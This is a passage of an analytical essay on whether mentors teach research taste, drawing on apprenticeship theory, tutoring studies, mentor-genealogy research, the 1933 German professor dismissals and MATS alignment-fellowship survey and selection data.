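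Lave and Wenger call this kind of learning legitimate peripheral participation. It is legitimate because the newcomer has an accepted place in the group, and peripheral because they do a small part of the real work while seeing how the rest gets done. Since careful work can't rescue a badly chosen research problem, a mentee could start by checking the results of a nearly finished paper, then design experiments for someone else's question, and only then choose a question. They would see from checking the paper which results turned out to matter and which took weeks and ended up in an appendix.

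Doing real work is not enough if apprentices cannot watch experts do theirs. Lave and Wenger contrast the tailors with apprentice butchers in American supermarkets, whose managers put them on the meat-wrapping machine because they were most useful there. An apprentice might wrap meat for years. In some shops the machine was in a separate room, so apprentices could not watch the experienced butchers cut meat. One apprentice said "I'm scared to go in the back room", because everyone in there knew so much more. A research mentee could end up in the same position by running experiments every day without ever attending a meeting where the mentor turns down an idea.

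In *Situating Learning in Communities of Practice* (1991), Lave writes that masters usually have little direct effect on how apprentices learn, but often matter a great deal because they give newcomers access to the work. She also thinks that much of what Western observers attribute to teaching happens between learners at slightly different stages. The tailors encouraged this by taking on a new apprentice only every few years, so that apprentices in the same shop had different jobs. In a passage reproduced in New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning*, Lave and Wenger describe legitimate peripheral participation as a way of understanding how people learn, not as "a teaching technique".

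If Lave is right, close supervision matters less than the apprenticeship claim implies. A mentor who brought a newcomer into a group of good researchers and then said little might do almost as much good as one who explained things for hours. The two accounts would be hard to distinguish in practice, because mentees usually get a mentor and a research group at the same time.

The tailors are only modest evidence for either account. Lave reports that at least 85% of apprentices finished and went on working as tailors, but she had no comparable group who learned tailoring another way. The apprentices also needed no tests and little praise or blame, because everyone could see their progress in the clothes they made. Nobody can judge a newly chosen research problem that easily, so a mentee who only watches and joins in may never discover that they are choosing badly unless someone tells them.

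### Wentworth's apprentice

John Wentworth's account of his 2021 experiment is a rare detailed description of someone trying to teach these skills to a newcomer. He had been telling people that with more funding, he would take on an apprentice. He planned to advertise, screen applicants for basic technical skills and compatibility, and then choose one at random, because a brilliant apprentice might have succeeded with any teacher and he wanted to know whether his training worked.

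He had a mathematical reason for preferring training to selection. Suppose good research requires five unrelated skills, each of which one person in ten has. An employer would have to test about 100,000 people to find one with all five, and every further skill would multiply that number by ten. Teaching five skills should take at most about five times as long as teaching one, if learning one doesn't make the others harder. These numbers are only an illustration, and selection would be easier if the skills were related, but this reasoning is why he was willing to work with almost anyone.

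Before Wentworth could advertise for an apprentice, Aysajan, a lecturer at a Canadian business school, posted *Can I be Your Apprentice?* (2021), in which he offered to work for free. Wentworth accepted. He thought Aysajan's CV was typical enough for a fair test, but worried slightly that someone else bold enough to write such a post might be hard to find if the experiment were repeated.

The plan was for Aysajan to spend a few months practising on what Wentworth calls "problems we don't understand", which specialists can't solve with the knowledge available. They mostly avoided alignment because it is hard to practise in. In one exercise, Aysajan looked for systems other than probability that satisfy the assumptions of Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from a few requirements for consistent reasoning. He also set out to read Wikipedia's lists of unsolved problems and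 every course description in the MIT or Caltech catalogue. Wentworth asked him which magic powers or science-fiction technologies he would like to have. The aim was to settle on ten to twenty hard problems and draw his projects from them.

Wentworth did not choose a measure of success, because he expected a good result to be obvious and did not want to invent a proxy that failed to capture what mattered. This is reasonable if the training produces an outstanding researcher, but if the researcher improves only slightly or not at all, nobody can tell how much the training contributed.

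Wentworth later explained in comments below *The Apprentice Experiment* that the practice never properly got going, partly because he had given Aysajan so much freedom to choose problems. They had spent much of the early period on problem choice, including "Hamming questions" (what are the most important problems in your field, and why aren't you working on them?). He came to think this should have waited. He had also taught technical material too early, before noticing that Aysajan needed practice in thinking of typical examples of an idea.

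He also concluded, from teaching at MATS the following year, that groups of about three people working full-time on the same problem in the same room stayed much more focused than people in other arrangements, given the same amount of his attention. *MATS Models* (2022) describes the teams he set up, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a third person who explained ideas and kept discussions moving. He had first tried about half of the exercises in that post with Aysajan, and one participant wrote up the MATS workshops so that others could try them alone.

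A single apprenticeship, judged by the teacher, cannot show what works, but Wentworth's advice to leave problem choice until later fits the other accounts. The apprentice tailors learned to cut cloth last, and cognitive apprenticeship ends with exploration. Nanda tells newcomers to expect to get their problems from a mentor or an established research agenda while they master skills that give quicker feedback. If these accounts are correct, a fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks could easily end before a mentee is ready to choose a problem alone.

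But mentees don't have to wait that long to start practising. A bad choice wastes effort only if someone acts on it, and predicting which ideas a mentor will reject takes a few minutes. A mentee could work on an assigned project all week and still judge five other ideas, much as the tailors' apprentices handled pieces of cloth long before anyone let them cut one.

### How much one-to-one teaching helps

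Wentworth also expected his apprentice to benefit from a famous effect of one-to-one tutoring. In 1984, the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that such tutoring raised pupils' results by two standard deviations, or "two sigma", which would take an average pupil to the 98th percentile.

Paul von Hippel, a professor at the University of Texas, examined Bloom's evidence in Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (2024). Bloom had relied on the dissertations of two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, who randomly assigned children to ordinary lessons or tutoring for three weeks, in either probability or map-making. The tutored children scored about two standard deviations higher, but when they did badly on a quiz, their tutors also corrected their mistakes and gave them another quiz. A third group had ordinary lessons with the same kind of correction and retesting, and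 scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher than children who had only the lessons. This leaves about 0.9 for the tutoring itself, and some of that may have come from the tutors' special training.

Other research has found much smaller effects than Bloom's. A 2020 review of 96 randomised studies found an average benefit of 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil up about 14 percentile points, and none of the studies reached two standard deviations. A 1982 review of 65 studies, published before Bloom's article, found an average of 0.33. These are still good results, since most attempts to improve education achieve 0.1 or less. They support the idea that individual attention helps people learn, but they give no reason to expect a mentor to transform an ordinary newcomer.

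In these studies, schoolchildren learned material their tutors already knew, so the averages are weak evidence of how quickly anyone learns to choose research problems. But more than half of Bloom's effect came from correction and retesting, which the children in the third group received without a personal tutor. If research taste is similar, much of the benefit of a mentor may come from making predictions and finding out which were wrong.

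In the 1982 review, tutoring improved scores by 0.84 standard deviations on narrow tests that the researchers had written themselves, but by only 0.27 on broader standardised tests. Predicting a mentor's verdicts is like the narrow test, so a mentee who gets much better at it may have improved only a little at choosing problems that turn out to matter.

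## What studies of scientists and their students show

Physics, chemistry and mathematics are old enough for researchers to follow whole careers and check whether the students of outstanding scientists become outstanding themselves. If close supervision passes on good judgment, as the third premise of the apprenticeship claim holds, these students should do better than others, and they do, often by a wide margin. But outstanding scientists also attract better students, have more money and know more people, so a student's success does not prove that the mentor taught them anything. Researchers call a difference in results a selection effect when it arises because mentors started with different students, not because they taught them differently. Researchers in this area spend most of their effort trying to rule it out.

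### What Nobel laureates remember learning

The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed 41 of the 56 Nobel laureates then living in the United States for *Scientific Elite* (1977). Robert Merton drew on her interviews in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) and reported that nearly all the laureates stressed finding problems as well as solving them. They thought a "sense of taste, of judgment" in picking problems of fundamental importance mattered most in their work, and they typically said they had acquired it during their training. One remembered a leading chemist who had taught him to look for important things instead of working on endless detail. Another had learned in a European laboratory that unimportant experiments were just as hard as important ones, and often harder.

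This is unusually direct support for the apprenticeship claim, because the laureates were discussing problem choice, not technique. But they were recalling their youth decades later, and the interviews are subject to survivorship bias because they left out everyone who had worked in the same laboratories and gone on to an ordinary career.

Some of what the laureates learned may have been confidence. Merton thought working near eminent scientists showed novices they could aim high and still cope, and that no lecture could show them this. He also described most of the laureates as exceptionally self-assured, and at least one of them seems to have had good judgment of his own from the start. Early in his career, someone gave him a problem that could not fail because the method was well established. He chose instead to work on something nobody knew anything about, and it led to one of his main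 contributions.

Merton reports that 34 of 55 American laureates had worked as young men under another Nobel prizewinner. In Zuckerman's later count, it was 48 of 92. However, Chariker, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis* (2017) that most of the laureates Zuckerman interviewed had chosen their mentors carefully, and had generally joined them before either won the prize. They later chose their own students just as carefully. Universities sorted people in a similar way. According to Merton, six universities trained 22% of American doctoral graduates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69% of those who went on to win a Nobel Prize.

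Chariker and colleagues also used a public database of who trained whom to count the academic relatives of 57,831 scientists, including 402 laureates. The laureates had more laureates among their academic ancestors, descendants and close relatives than other scientists did. Good teaching would produce this pattern, but so would good scientists and good students seeking each other out.

Family trees can also make the links between laureates look more remarkable than they are. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people* discusses an analysis in which 702 of 736 laureates belong to one academic family. In the database that Chariker and colleagues used, the largest family contained 85% of the laureates, but also 71% of all the scientists listed.

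### Mentors who had not yet won their prizes

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to address the selection effect by matching mentors who would later win a scientific prize with mentors who didn't win one but had equally good records up to that point. They matched mentors on 11 attributes, including field, gender, university rank, citations, publications and number of students, and did so year by year for attributes that changed over time. Their data covered 37,157 mentors and mentees in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published nearly 1.2 million papers between 1960 and 2017.

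A student choosing among these mentors would have had no obvious way to tell which would win a prize, so each should have attracted equally good students. If the future prizewinners' students did better, the reason should be an ability of the mentor's that their record did not yet show. Ma and colleagues included only prizewinners' students who graduated before the prize, then repeated the comparison using only those who graduated at least ten years before it. They also excluded citations to papers that mentor and mentee wrote together.

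They summarise the result as a two- to fourfold rise in a mentee's chance of major success. The size of the advantage depends heavily on whether one adjusts for other differences between the mentees:

| Outcome for the mentee | Unadjusted ratio | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% interval for the adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Joined the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
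| Became a "superstar" (both of the above, and in the top quarter of the field for citations) | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.3 |

The intervals were calculated from the standard errors in the paper. For outcomes this rare, an odds ratio is nearly equal to how many times as likely the outcome is. If one comparable mentee in a hundred would win a prize, for example, an odds ratio of 2.1 raises this to about two in a hundred. The intervals for Academy membership and superstardom only just exclude a ratio of 1, which would mean no difference.

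The adjusted figures are safer, but they may be too low. Ma and colleagues adjusted for the mentee's own citations, among other things. If good mentors help mentees write papers that get cited, this adjustment removes part of the benefit being measured.

The two groups of mentees looked similar when they started out. They found first jobs at equally prestigious universities, and a sample of IQ scores from Mensa showed no significant difference. For about ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' mentees had weaker records, averaging 28 citations a year compared with 37, but then they overtook the others. In Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020), Brian Uzzi suggests that solid, uncontroversial work is easier to publish, while the value of better ideas takes longer to become clear.

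Of all the study's results, this slow start looks most like research taste, because people who have learned to choose important problems over easy ones might well publish less at first. It also shows that evaluating mentors quickly can mislead, since a study that stopped after five years would have favoured the wrong ones.

### Tacit knowledge and its rivals

Ma and colleagues offer tacit knowledge as "a possible account" of their findings, and they reach it by elimination. The matched mentors had similar publication records, so those records don't explain the difference. Expertise in a particular subject probably doesn't either, because mentees did better when their topics differed from the mentor's and when they wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. That leaves some skill that people can take with them to a new subject. Their examples are selecting problems, framing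 questions, responding to reviewers and presenting results with style. Roberta Sinatra, who studies social systems using very large data sets, told Chemistry World that she was impressed by the careful controls and that "hidden know-how" passing from mentor to mentee made sense of the results.

This argument by elimination leaves several alternatives open. One is that students may have been able to recognise a future prizewinner. Zuckerman's laureates seem to have done so, since they generally chose their mentors before those mentors won the prize. A bright student who talks to two professors for an hour each can see a difference in ability that doesn't show up in citation counts.

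A few such students could be enough to produce the result. Suppose one new student in ten is exceptional, and that exceptional students have a 10% chance of winning a prize while the rest have a 1% chance. If a mentor had a typical mix of students, 1.9% of them would win a prize. If a future prizewinner attracted three exceptional students in every ten, 3.7% would win one, almost twice the rate, even if the mentor taught them nothing. First jobs and IQ scores might not reveal the difference if these students' talent took years to show.

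A mentor's reputation could also explain some of the advantage. Famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, which Merton called the Matthew effect. One laureate said that junior researchers who continue in research often gain acceptance from having worked with a famous name. A mentee who graduated ten years before the mentor's prize can still benefit, because they may be hoping for a prize of their own ten years after it. According to *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, prizes have multiplied, yet they increasingly go to a fairly small network of elite scientists and their mentees.

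Ma and colleagues' own results hint that connections matter. Having a mentor in the National Academy of Sciences roughly doubled a mentee's odds of joining it, while having a future prizewinner as a mentor multiplied them by only 1.4. Members' advantage as mentors is largest for the honour they help to award by electing new members, though they may also be better teachers.

The 11 attributes don't include research funding or equipment, and two mentors can have the same number of coauthors even if one has much more useful contacts. Ma and colleagues partly address this by adjusting for whether a mentee had a prizewinning coauthor, but an introduction can lead to a job or an invitation without leading to a joint paper.

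Mentees who succeed on new topics may also do so for reasons other than good judgment learned from their mentors. They may get more of the credit they deserve once they move to a new subject. One of Zuckerman's laureates explained that when someone has published only with well-known people, employers wonder how much of the work that person did. The most capable mentees may also be the most willing to leave a mentor's subject, in which case their success would come from their ability rather than their independence.

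### How far mentees move from their mentors

Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Exaptation*, looked more closely at how far successful mentees move away from their mentors' topics, using about 500,000 mentorship records from chemistry, neuroscience and physics. For each pair, they built a network of the mentor's and mentee's papers, linked any two that a later paper had cited together, and treated dense clusters as topics. They called a topic primary if the mentor had published an above-median share of papers on it, and secondary otherwise.

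Mentees got the smallest share of their impact from their mentors' primary topics. About 37% had more impact than their mentor on the mentor's secondary topics but less on the primary ones, while the reverse was true for only about 1%. The most cited fifth of mentees usually combined some of the mentor's topics with new ones. Mentees who moved a moderate distance from the mentor's work had more impact on average than those who stayed very close or went very far. This qualifies Ma and colleagues' finding that more distance went with more success.

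The study's method may account for part of the link between new topics and success. Xing and colleagues ignored any topic with fewer than ten papers, so a topic counted as new only if the mentee had written at least ten papers on it and the mentor had never worked on it. Prolific researchers can reach that threshold more easily, and they tend to collect more citations whatever they work on. The relationship with distance held after adjustment for career length and early output, but the full models explained only about 16% to 20% of the variation in mentees' impact.

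The timing of collaboration also mattered. In chemistry and neuroscience, mentees who wrote more papers with their mentor in their first five years had more long-term impact, while those who wrote more with their mentor after that had less. In physics, even early collaboration was associated with lower impact. The pattern in chemistry and neuroscience could arise if mentees learn by working closely with a mentor and then need to choose problems on their own, but it could also arise if weaker researchers never managed to become independent of their mentors.

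Two mentors may be better than one, particularly if they disagree about what is interesting. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 life scientists, mostly neuroscientists, who had one mentor for their doctorate and another as a postdoctoral researcher. They compared the vocabulary of mentors' and trainees' abstracts to measure how similar their work was, leaving out papers they had written together. Trainees were most likely to continue in academic research if their two mentors' work was dissimilar and their own papers resembled the work of both.

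Someone who combines two mentors' approaches has done more than copy one of them, which is encouraging for the idea that mentees develop their own judgment. But Liénard and colleagues counted people as continuing in research if they had trained at least one student or postdoctoral researcher, which 60% of the sample never did. That measures whether people got and kept a job, and two dissimilar mentors also know more potential employers between them. The number of people each mentor had trained predicted a trainee's future much better than any similarity between their papers. The odds of continuing rose by 8.9% for each additional person per decade that the postdoctoral mentor had trained.

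Combining mentors from different specialisms also seems risky. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) analysed the careers of more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Scientists with several supervisors did better on average than those with one, but those whose supervisors came from different specialisms were more likely to train many students later and also more likely to train none.

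All these comparisons involve different mentors, who may differ in many ways. In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) compared students trained by the same mentors at different times. They took 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960 and counted how many students each went on to train. This is a rough measure of success, since mathematicians who trained more students also published more and were more likely to belong to the National Academy of Sciences. They then estimated what to expect by randomly shuffling the links between mentors and students while keeping everyone's graduation dates the same.

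When a mentor trained ten or more students, those who graduated in the first third of the mentor's career went on to train 29% more students than expected, while those who graduated in the last third trained 31% fewer. This is the opposite of what one would expect if mentors' judgment improved with experience and their students absorbed it. Ma and colleagues similarly found that a mentor's later students were less likely to win prizes.

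Malmgren and colleagues suggest that successful mentors may spend less time on each student as their careers progress, or that students who hope to train many others may seek out such mentors early in the mentors' careers. They also found that mentors with fewer than three students trained people who went on to have 37% more students than expected, perhaps because these mentors gave each student more attention. If so, a fairly good researcher with plenty of time may be a better mentor than a very good one with none. But the finding about age may not apply outside mathematics. Liénard and colleagues found that life sciences trainees with more senior postdoctoral mentors were slightly more likely to continue in research.

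### Professors who suddenly disappeared

Randomly assigning students to mentors would be the clearest way to find out what mentors contribute, but no university would allow it. The Nazi government's dismissal of professors provides a substitute. On 7 April 1933, it passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most German professors. By the end of 1934, universities had dismissed 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors. Those 41 had produced almost half of the profession's recent work, weighted by citations.

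The losses were very uneven. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematics professors. When the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert how mathematics there was doing without Jewish influence, Hilbert replied that there was "really none any more". Berlin lost five of its 13 professors, and 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the dismissals to study the careers of 690 students who received mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He measured each department's quality by how often other researchers had cited its professors' work, and compared how students fared in departments that suddenly changed and in those that did not. Average quality rose in ten of the 18 departments that dismissed someone, because the people who left had weaker records than those who stayed. This makes it easier to separate the effect of having good professors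 from the general disruption of losing some.

An increase of one standard deviation in department quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, of becoming a full professor by 10 points, and of ever being cited in a mathematics journal by 16 points. These effects are large, given that 24% of all the students published in a top journal, 19% became full professors and 30% were ever cited. The students' choice of university did not cause the dismissals, so selection is a much less plausible explanation here than in the studies of academic family trees.

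However, Waldinger's figures measure the effect of having better professors in the department, not of having a better mentor. A department also provides lectures, seminars and other students to talk to. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reported that the dismissals did most harm to students whose own supervisors were highly cited, which suggests that supervision mattered. But a student who lost a supervisor halfway through a dissertation also lost help finishing it and job recommendations from someone famous. Most of the expelled professors left Germany almost at once and could do little for their former students.

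The dismissals affected established researchers differently. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of a professor's own department had no effect on how much they produced, but the quality of their coauthors had a strong effect. The apprenticeship claim would predict this if professors had already learned what they needed from the people around them. Waldinger's explanation is that young researchers depend on their department because they don't yet have a professional network outside it. Both explanations could be true, and neither implies that students were learning to choose problems.

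In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang followed the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who had died prematurely and unexpectedly. After the death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by an average of 5% to 8% and did not recover. The losses depended more on how close a coauthor's research was to the dead scientist's than on whether the two had worked in the same place.

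Since nobody chose when these scientists would die, the study isolates what a star was still contributing to other people's work. That is almost the reverse of the evidence needed to support the apprenticeship claim, because collaborators should keep any good judgment they had already learned from the star. A lasting drop suggests that the star had been supplying something they could not replace, such as a stream of new ideas. However, the drop is small enough that the collaborators could also have learned a great deal, and many of them were established scientists rather than students.

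### Good careers and good choices

Together, the expulsions and the academic family trees make it very likely that working with good scientists helps people become successful ones. But none of these researchers measured whether such work makes people better at choosing problems. A prize or a highly cited paper takes a good question, but also skilled work, some luck and other people's attention. A mentee who learned only to run experiments carefully and write clear papers would also have a better career.

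The studies of topics come closer, but they measure how far mentees moved from their mentors' topics, not whether the new topics were better. An alignment researcher who left a mentor's work on lie-detecting probes to build yet another flattery test would count as more independent. The records also do not show whether the student or the mentor thought of a project, so when a student's first paper does well, the mentor may have supplied the question.

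Only Zuckerman's laureates spoke directly about problem choice, and they did so from memory. To measure whether mentors improve it, researchers would have to record the problems students considered and rejected as well as those they chose, check whether their choices improved after several years with a mentor, and wait to find out which problems turned out to be important. Databases of dissertations and citations are not enough, because they contain only finished projects.

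## What alignment training programs show

Alignment training programs are too new for anyone to have followed their alumni through whole careers, but they collect some information that dissertation databases lack. MATS has asked mentees to rate their own research taste before and after the program, asked mentors to rate the same mentees, and tested applicants' taste before assigning them a mentor. These records come closer to measuring problem choice than prizes and citations do, although most of them come from MATS evaluating its own program.

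### How MATS works in 2026

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's application data, describes three stages of selection. Applicants first gave their background and picked broad research areas, called tracks. An AI model then screened out people who clearly fell short and scored the others against rubrics. For experimental research, half the score came from research skills, 35% from technical skills and 15% from soft skills. Roughly the top 600 then applied to individual streams, each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda. The mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, and those near the top of the rankings got offers.

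The main MATS program lasts 10 to 12 weeks. According to MATS, most mentees agree on a project's scope with their mentor in the early weeks and finish by presenting a poster to other safety researchers. About 75% then continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, where MATS expects them to work with "high autonomy". The extension makes up about 60% of the total time people spend at MATS. If newcomers have to master other skills before they can choose problems, they probably do most of their choosing during the extension. However, the surveys in which mentees rated their own taste covered only the main program.

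Streams differ in how often mentors meet their mentees and in who picks the project. MATS gave these details for four of its autumn 2026 streams:

| Stream | Meetings with mentors | Who chooses the project |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center (mathematical explanations of neural networks) | At least an hour a week, often two or three | Mentor and mentee together, guided by the center's research goals |
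| Anthropic researchers | Weekly | Mentors pitch projects and mentees can too; mentees try some out for about a week, then state their preferences |
| Tests of AI for cyber defence | An hour a week | Mentors assign the direction, and mentees have a lot of freedom in how to pursue it |
| AI for biosecurity | Half an hour twice a week | The mentee, if the mentor agrees |

In the cyber defence stream, mentees can practise tactical taste every day but never have to decide what is worth working on. The trial week in the Anthropic stream gives mentees more practice at choosing projects, because they can compare several real ones before committing. In summer 2023, about a quarter of mentees said they had complete control over their research direction, and another quarter picked from a list or had a project assigned. The rest were somewhere in between.

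In winter 2023–24, MATS found that mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with each mentee, or 5% of a 40-hour week. Research managers also ask mentees each week how the project is going and what is holding it up, and pass the answers on to the mentor. Ethan Perez, the first mentor to try this arrangement, said the managers' notes provided "almost all of the value" of his own individual check-ins. This suggests that mentors can delegate much of the project tracking and save their time for questions of judgment.

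Mentees also have reason to hide bad ideas from their mentors, because a mentor's endorsement helps determine who gets an extension. Rocket, Gil and colleagues noticed this problem in the summer 2023 program, which they helped run. At the time, MATS's coaches kept their conversations with mentees confidential from mentors. The research managers who replaced them share more with mentors, which makes supervision easier but gives mentees less privacy. Mentees will learn from guessing a mentor's verdict and getting it wrong, but they may not want to do so in front of someone who is assessing them.

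Neel Nanda selects his mentees through a trial program. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a post on a research mailing list, announced that he would invite about 32 of the best applicants to a five-week online program and then keep only some of them. When he did this in winter 2023–24, he admitted 30 people and kept ten. All 30 spent three weeks watching him do research live, discussing papers and brainstorming open problems, and then two weeks on a research project in pairs. He based his decisions mainly on those projects. The 20 people he turned away therefore still got a short apprenticeship, including the chance to watch an expert think aloud.

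### What mentees say they gained

After the summer 2023 program, 61% of mentees told Rocket and colleagues that at least half of its value came from their mentor. The following winter, 38% of mentees named mentorship as the most valuable part of the program, and a quarter of respondents didn't name any part. The two surveys asked different questions, so the drop from 61% to 38% doesn't mean that mentors had become less useful.

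Other mentees may matter about as much as mentors. In the winter survey, half of the people who didn't choose mentorship chose their peers. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 replied, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 72% called mentorship either the most valuable part or a significant part of what they gained, and 82% said the same of their peers. One mentee from summer 2023 said that people spent all day telling each other which approaches would fail and which had little impact. The mentee thought this had made them perhaps three times better at revising their research direction.

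In Jean Lave's account of apprenticeship, learners pick up a lot from each other once a master has given them access to the work. One alumnus surveyed in 2024 said the most valuable thing was absorbing experienced researchers' view of the world, which came mostly from mentors, but "other contact with experienced people fills the same niche".

Some mentees praised their mentors for guiding their research, but didn't describe learning research taste themselves. One thought they would have worked on "far less promising stuff" without their mentor's sense of research taste. Another said their research would have been much less valuable if they had done it alone. Both comments show that mentors improved these mentees' choice of problem during the program, but not whether either mentee could choose a good problem a year later without help.

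In surveys at the start and end of the winter 2023–24 program, mentees also answered a more direct question about taste, rating from 1 to 10 how well they could adjust a research direction on their own. A 5 meant they could tell when they were stuck but not necessarily find a better direction, and an 8 meant they could typically find and pursue good directions independently. The average rating rose by 1.35 points, less than half the gap between those two levels. Mentees reported bigger gains in technical skill (1.53 points) and in knowledge of major organisations' research agendas (1.93 points).

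A gain of 1.35 points in ten weeks is respectable if it is real, but it may be overstated, because people who have just finished a demanding program expect to have improved and MATS did not survey similar people outside the program. The ratings could also understate improvement, since MATS suggests that some mentees rated their own skills lower because they discovered how much they had been missing. The question was mainly about noticing confusion and abandoning unproductive directions, so it covers tactical taste better than problem choice.

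MATS asked separately about theories of change, which are closer to problem choice because they require mentees to explain why a project would make AI safer. Mentees' ratings of this ability rose by 1.25 points in the winter program. In the earlier summer survey, Rocket and colleagues found that people who reported more improvement in developing a theory of change tended to give their mentors less of the credit for the program's value, even after adjusting for how highly they rated their mentors. Rocket and colleagues think other parts of the program, such as coaching, may have encouraged this kind of thinking. The result is some evidence against the apprenticeship claim, although it is a correlation from a survey of at most 60 people.

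### Jobs and employers

MATS said in January 2026 that about 80% of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security. An earlier announcement gave the same percentage for people who finished the program before 2025. MATS's most recent figure is 75%, for everyone who took part before 2026. That group includes people who have had less time to find a job, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that results are getting worse.

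Many of these people would probably have entered the field anyway. In winter 2023–24, 24% of mentees said that without MATS they would most likely have done alignment research alone, and 13% said they would most likely have done it with another mentor. A job in safety is also weak evidence of research taste, because the figure includes research engineers who only carry out other people's ideas.

Alumni say that MATS gave them credentials and connections as well as skills. In a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, summarised elsewhere in MATS's unsigned analysis, 32 people said that better research or technical skills had helped them. Another 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. Skills were the most common single answer, although the MATS commentary says that alumni named them less often than connections and credentials,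 which together received 75 mentions. The survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

The importance of references fits what employers told MATS in 23 interviews in late 2025. John Teichman conducted the interviews and wrote them up for MATS, which calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Senior researchers have very little time to supervise, so organisations want to hire people who need hardly any supervision. They trust the word of someone they know who has worked with the candidate more than an interview or even a publication. Some complained that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

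This complaint matters for the apprenticeship claim as well as for hiring. A mentee's project might be excellent because the mentee learned to make good decisions or because the mentor made them. If an experienced employer cannot tell which after three months, the quality of MATS projects cannot show how much taste the program taught. The difference should be easier to see during an extension, when mentees work with less guidance, but only those who have already impressed their mentor and the reviewers get an extension.

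Employers also suggested that mentors complete a standard evaluation when a mentee leaves, scoring research taste, speed, communication and independence separately. MATS mentors already rate mentees on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but not on taste. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, also unsigned, reports that a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these ratings across four cohorts. If the four ratings were unrelated, the figure would be about 25%. According to the analysis, this reflects a halo effect, in which mentors mostly record one general impression of a mentee.

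That conclusion is a little too strong. If every pair of ratings were equally related, these percentages would correspond to correlations of about 0.47 to 0.59, which could arise if people who are good at one part of research tend to be good at the others. Still, a separate score for taste might not measure something separate, because a mentor who likes a mentee's work may give high scores for everything.

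### Teaching taste or selecting for it

MATS says it tries both to select and to develop people with good research taste. Rocket and colleagues' first lesson from the summer 2023 program was that MATS should filter applicants better. They thought some mentees were unlikely to do research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and that a better application process could have identified them in advance.

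Wentworth's *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* makes a fuller case for training over selection. If a project needs five unrelated skills, each at a level that only 1 in 32 people reach, about one person in 34 million (32⁵) will have them all. With seven such skills, it is one in 34 billion, several times the number of people alive. Each extra skill makes qualified people 32 times rarer but only adds to the time needed for training. Wentworth therefore expects training to work better than selection whenever a problem demands many rare skills, provided that someone knows how to teach them.

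The argument depends heavily on the skills being uncorrelated. Wentworth admits that they are correlated, but thinks too weakly to change the conclusion. Yet even modest correlations make a big difference to his example. If the five skills follow normal distributions and each pair has a correlation of 0.3, about one person in 14,000 is in the top 1 in 32 for all five. At a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about one in 1,600. MATS had 2,200 applicants for a single program, and they were far more likely than a random person to have the right skills. Selection may therefore work quite well for five skills, though too few people would qualify if the list got long enough.

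Wentworth also offers a reason why so few institutions train people systematically. They need a test of the skill to know whether training works, but once they have one, they can use it to choose people who already have the skill, which is usually cheaper than inventing a training program. A reviewer of his post wrote that programs in AI and rationality seemed to have worked mostly by selection. The reviewer suggested selecting for the skill that is hardest to teach and training people in the others.

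Replying to a critic of MATS in comments below the post *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that more and more MATS mentors care mainly about how well applicants can carry out research. If research taste is the hardest skill to teach, mentors should instead be choosing people who already have it. But Kidd added that most of the technical mentors this critic rated highly seemed to think people could learn strategy and research taste on the job. The critic agreed that people often can, but worried that the program was admitting people who did not care enough about the risks from AI.

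If mentors choose people for their ability to run experiments, it becomes more plausible that alumni with good taste learned it afterwards. But Kidd was reporting an impression of what mentors believe, and mentors may be wrong that taste comes with experience. The belief may also be convenient for them, because a mentor with ten weeks to finish a paper has more use for someone who can run experiments quickly than for someone with strong opinions about which paper to write. Another mentor in the discussion pointed out that mentees have a similar incentive, since a project with a visible result helps their careers more than three months of careful thought.

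Participants disagree about whether tighter selection has brought in better people. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Kidd said measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently risen, while the critic thought the typical mentee had got worse. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth programs thought quality had fallen slightly, although the fourth had also included more very incompetent people.

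The unsigned analysis does not support either side. Mentors' average overall rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the four programs from summer 2024 to winter 2026. Mentors may compare each mentee with others in the same group, and the average would then barely move however much the applicants improved. For the same reason, a steady average cannot show whether mentors are teaching better or worse than before.

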